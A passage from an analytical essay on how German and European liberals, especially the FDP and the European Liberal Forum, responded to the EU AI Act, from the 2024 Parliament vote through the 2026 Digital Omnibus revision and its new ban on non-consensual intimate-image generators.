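Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote, a website that compiles Parliament's voting records, 80 Renew members voted for it, two voted against, seven abstained and 13 did not vote. The FDP's five members, including Hahn, could all have been among the 80 supporters or the seven who abstained, so the group totals do not show whether the party maintained its opposition in the vote. Of the 49 members who abstained, 19 were German, but at least 12 of those 19 were from outside Renew.

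In Renew Europe's press release that day, Hahn praised the sandboxes, the risk classification and a definition of AI that matched the OECD's. She said she had wanted a law friendlier to innovation but considered it important that developers now had a legal framework. She did not mention biometric recognition, the subject of her protest two months earlier.

### Stricter national rules

Digital rights groups continued to press the point. *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi, 2024) criticised "glaring loopholes" that threatened to undermine the law's purpose. On the day of the vote, 17 organisations asked the Bundestag to ban remote biometric identification in Germany. Their letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024), warned that the exceptions for police and security authorities invited states across Europe to expand public surveillance. One signatory was LOAD, a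 liberal digital policy association, so the demand had liberal support outside Parliament.

The letter relied on the fact that member states may adopt stricter rules for both live and retrospective identification, which defenders of the Act could also cite in reply. This is a strong protection against live searches, because they remain illegal until a country passes a law to permit them. The Act requires no such law for searches of recordings, and a country that wants tighter limits has to write them itself.

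German politics soon moved in the other direction. In October 2024 the coalition, with FDP votes, passed a bill that would have let federal police compare suspects' faces with photographs on the internet. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked it. The FDP lost all its seats in the Bundestag in February 2025, and in April 2026 a new federal cabinet proposed similar powers, as Biometric Update reported. In July the Bundestag approved AI cameras at railway stations, which Schwarzbeck (2026) called unworthy of a democracy in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*. Some such cameras only detect unusual behaviour and do not identify faces.

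The October 2024 vote weakens the claim that the FDP consistently defended anonymity against the state. Nine months after Hahn's protest in Brussels, her party colleagues in Berlin accepted a form of facial search for serious cases. The Act's permission for stricter national rules therefore helps only where a majority is willing to adopt them, and in Germany even a government that had promised anonymity did not adopt them.

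## How the final law was judged, and its 2026 revision

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation is not known to have judged the finished AI Act as a whole since the December 2023 deal, or to have reacted to the law's 2026 revision, though it may have done either. The closest thing to a verdict is Mirković's praise for the Act in a December 2025 text about human rights work. Fuller liberal judgements come from FDP politicians and from two books by the European Liberal Forum, one of which the foundation supported.

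### The 2024 book on regulating AI

In December 2024, four months after the Act entered into force, the European Liberal Forum published *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Its three editors approved of the law's risk-based approach and thought it could support both innovation and public trust. They worried most that national laws could overlap or conflict with the Act, and they wanted governments to bring their own rules into line with it. They did not call for a shorter law in their introduction.

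Several of the eleven chapters discuss problems in applying the final text. Đorđe Krivokapić, Andrea Nikolić and Ivona Živković examined the definition of AI, which determines what the law covers. Under the final definition, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. They offered guidelines for distinguishing such systems from ordinary software, which the FDP had wanted to keep outside the law. Fabio Ashtar Telarico used Bulgaria as an example of the difficulties smaller and poorer countries face in supervising AI. He recommended stronger national authorities, partly to protect them from the influence of large technology companies.

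Šárka Shoup's chapter, "We Do Not Want Big Brother in the EU", covers mass surveillance and biometric systems as well as the economic effect on businesses, so the book still included both liberal aims. However, according to the book's disclaimer, the views are the authors' alone.

### A benefits system in Slovenia

The book's most detailed case is about the state's own use of AI. Dejan Ravšelj and Matej Babšek studied e-Welfare, a system Slovenia introduced in 2012 to process applications for social benefits. It gathers data about applicants and helps social work centres decide what they are entitled to. The AI Act generally treats software that assesses entitlement to public benefits as high-risk.

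Ravšelj and Babšek used interviews, focus groups and earlier studies, and found that automation sped up decisions and saved administrative costs. It also caused large-scale mistakes. In 2021 a technical error in obtaining income data from the tax administration meant that about 20% of recipients were underpaid child benefit. Slovenian NGOs criticised the lack of personal support for vulnerable people, who may struggle to use the system alone.

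The two researchers wanted people to be able to step in on complex or sensitive cases. They also called for regular bias checks, processes that auditors can fully examine and clear ways to challenge a decision. They saw the AI Act as a foundation and recommended further rules tailored to welfare. As warnings, they cited two cases from the Netherlands, where a court stopped a fraud detection system in 2020 for violating the right to privacy and the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

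Some of their findings are better supported than others. They listed objectivity among the system's strengths, arguing that algorithms reduce human bias, but did not compare its decisions with those caseworkers had made before 2012. The 2021 error is firmer evidence, though a faulty data transfer could just as easily have occurred in a system without AI. It mainly shows how many people one fault can affect when the same software handles every application.

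Ravšelj and Babšek also analysed a Commission dataset of 98 uses of AI in social protection across the EU. Only ten were meant to make public administration more transparent, and one to give citizens more control over it. Authorities adopted AI mostly to improve services and work more efficiently. The foundation's May 2024 article presented such digitalisation as a way for the state to regain trust, but the Slovenian case suggests that efficiency alone will not achieve this.

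### The 2025 study on Europe's future

The European Liberal Forum's *Designing Europe's Future*, published in November 2025, gives more attention to Europe's economic weakness. In her foreword, Hahn complained that fear and regulation had dominated the debate for too long, and said Europe's future in AI "will not be written in regulation". She wanted less red tape, a genuine single market for digital innovation, better access to capital and more effort to attract talent.

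In her introduction, Schulz (2025), one of the study's editors, described the enthusiasm for AI she had encountered on her US study trip with the foundation. She wished Europe had more of that willingness to take risks but did not see the United States as a model in every respect. The trip does not make the study a foundation publication, and unlike the 2024 book, the study does not list the foundation as a supporter.

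The most extensive recommendations come from Antonios Nestoras, a senior fellow at the Forum. By his figures, Europe received less than 7% of global private investment in AI in 2024 and had under 5% of the computing capacity for the most advanced models. He argued that Europe cannot rely on other countries copying its rules if it does not also build the technology. He therefore proposed:

- **Shared computing power.** A network of European supercomputers would give small companies, universities and public agencies credits for useful projects.
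- **Civic data trusts.** Democratically governed bodies would make high-quality data available in fields such as health, energy and transport.
- **Specialisation.** Europe would concentrate on health, sustainable industry, multilingual public services and resilient infrastructure instead of competing with American companies everywhere.
- **New institutions.** An AI ombudsman would handle complaints, and an AI safety agency would test models and watch for new risks.

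These proposals fit awkwardly with the foreword, in which Hahn put trust in people and innovation, "not in bureaucracy". Nestoras wanted the state to do more, with public money and at least two new public bodies. The study is therefore not simply a case for deregulation, though its foreword reads like one.

Gian Marco Bovenzi, a data risk specialist at Deloitte, made the study's most detailed criticism of the Act. He argued that companies often cannot tell which duties apply to them. For example, a company that licenses an AI tool and trains it further on its own data has few duties if it counts only as a user, but takes on the much heavier duties of a provider if its version counts as a new system. Article 25 of the Act sets the rule for high-risk systems. According to Bovenzi, the Commission's online compliance checker also reclassified companies as providers when no such system was involved.

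His example is more convincing than his complaint that the Act uses the word "provider" 517 times, because a long law can still be clear. But the Commission had already answered part of the question. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This helps most companies that adapt a model but does not settle every case involving a finished product.

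Bovenzi did not want to abolish the Act. He accepted that the bans and the high-risk rules might be justified, and mainly criticized the rules for general-purpose AI. He praised the EU's data protection law as clearer and less burdensome. This comparison was unusual for a liberal publication, since the FDP's Bundestag members had wanted authorities to apply that law more flexibly in sandboxes.

### From improving the Act to reducing it

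The FDP provides the clearest evidence that liberals had moved towards cutting back the Act. On 10 February 2025, less than two weeks before the German federal election, the party's parliamentary leader Christian Dürr demanded that the EU rework the law. According to the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025), he wanted to exempt the base models behind AI products, regulate only the finished products, and free research and development from regulatory requirements.

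His position on base models was a change from the FDP members' January 2023 paper, which had accepted some duties for the models' developers. But the FDP minister Wissing had already moved in the same direction in November 2023.

Dürr justified his demands by saying that Europe legislates before business models have emerged. That criticism fits the Commission's 2021 proposal better than the rules for general-purpose models, which the legislators worked out after ChatGPT had become a commercial product. His demand on research was largely redundant because the Act already exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions.

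Neither Dürr's statement nor Hahn's 2025 foreword mentions state surveillance, which Hahn had protested against in January 2024. The omission also reflects the change in tone, but both texts were about competitiveness, so it does not prove that either politician had given up the issue.

There is also good evidence that the liberal position stayed consistent. Hahn had warned of overregulation as early as 2021, and in 2023 the FDP's Bundestag members wanted a short high-risk list. The 2025 study still considered guardrails necessary and described the challenge as "not simplification alone, but predictability and proportionate enforcement", which is close to what liberals had wanted during the negotiations.

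On balance, FDP politicians shifted from shaping the law to cutting it back, while the position in the Forum's publications changed less. The 2024 book focused on making the Act work. The 2025 study added an investment programme and criticised the Act more sharply, but its editors still supported binding rules. Neither shift shows that the foundation changed its view.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

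The EU began to revise the Act before most of the high-risk duties applied. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Shumaker.

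In the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the German version of the final text, the legislators gave delays as a main reason for the change. Technical standards were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising and checking AI systems. Standards turn general duties into concrete steps. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, but a small company may need a standard to know which tests to run and how to document them. Without standards, compliance had cost more than expected.

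Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*. AI embedded in regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once standards were available, and by these dates at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates, which make planning easier for companies but mean the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready.

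The delay will partly meet the FDP's 2023 demand for timely guidance if the standards are ready well before the new dates. It does not shorten the list of high-risk uses, so the twenty-person firm that sells recruitment software still has the same core duties.

A machine that contains AI could fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. Besides changing the date, the Omnibus amends both laws so that the AI requirements for machines apply through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly through the AI Act. For other products, the Commission may limit individual AI Act duties if the product's own safety law already provides equivalent protection.

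The European Parliament and Council of the EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. For example, software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger serves a safety function, but software that only chooses which lift answers a call, to shorten waiting times, does not. This change is close to the FDP's 2023 demand to keep harmless systems off the high-risk list. The new treatment of products is the closest of all the changes to the earlier liberal programme.

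The Omnibus also extends some relief for small companies to firms that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. Companies that provide or use AI must now take measures to promote their staff's knowledge of it, whereas the 2024 text required them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. More companies may also process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. For example, an employer that uses ranking software could check whether the software disadvantages a particular group.

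### A new ban

The Omnibus also bans companies from selling AI systems intended to create sexual or intimate images, videos or audio of people without their consent, or depictions of child sexual abuse. The main targets are "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude image.

The ban can also apply to a general image generator. A provider breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. These could include removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to refuse such requests and filtering its output. A provider with effective safeguards may continue to offer its image generator but must respond when users find ways around them.

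Liberals did not demand this ban between 2021 and 2024. It partly fits the liberal principle of regulating uses rather than technology, because it prohibits a specific abuse and leaves image generation legal. But it also makes providers responsible for some misuse by their customers, which opponents of duties for model developers had resisted in 2023. The exception is reasonable because the provider can foresee the abuse and is often the only party able to block it before harm occurs.

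The ban protects people mainly from companies and private individuals, so it does little for the second liberal aim, limiting state surveillance. None of the main changes in the Omnibus tightens the rules on police facial recognition.

Dürr's most important demand also failed. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Act's rules for general-purpose models remain in place, along with its bans, high-risk category and penalties.

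The Omnibus matches some liberal demands, but this does not prove that liberals brought those changes about. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew Europe group, was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, according to Parliament's announcement of the deal. But calls for change also came from well beyond the liberal parties. Dürr cited the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as another supporter of reworking the Act. No known evidence connects the foundation to the revision.

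### Simplification or delay

The revision satisfied neither side completely. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised it from a position close to Dürr's. She considered the Act overregulation that demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real", and thought Brussels had only gained time. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, described the same deal as weakening the rules for industry.

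Raposo's description fits the recruitment firm, which has sixteen more months to do much the same work, but it understates the change for manufacturers. Some of their products may no longer count as high-risk, and Köver's description fits those manufacturers better.

Postponement also has drawbacks that a count of duties doesn't measure. Job applicants must wait longer for the protection of the high-risk rules, and a company that prepared for August 2026 has already paid for work that its competitors can put off. These arguments are strong against another delay but were weaker against the first, because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were ready. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will face the same choice, and companies will have less reason to trust the new dates.
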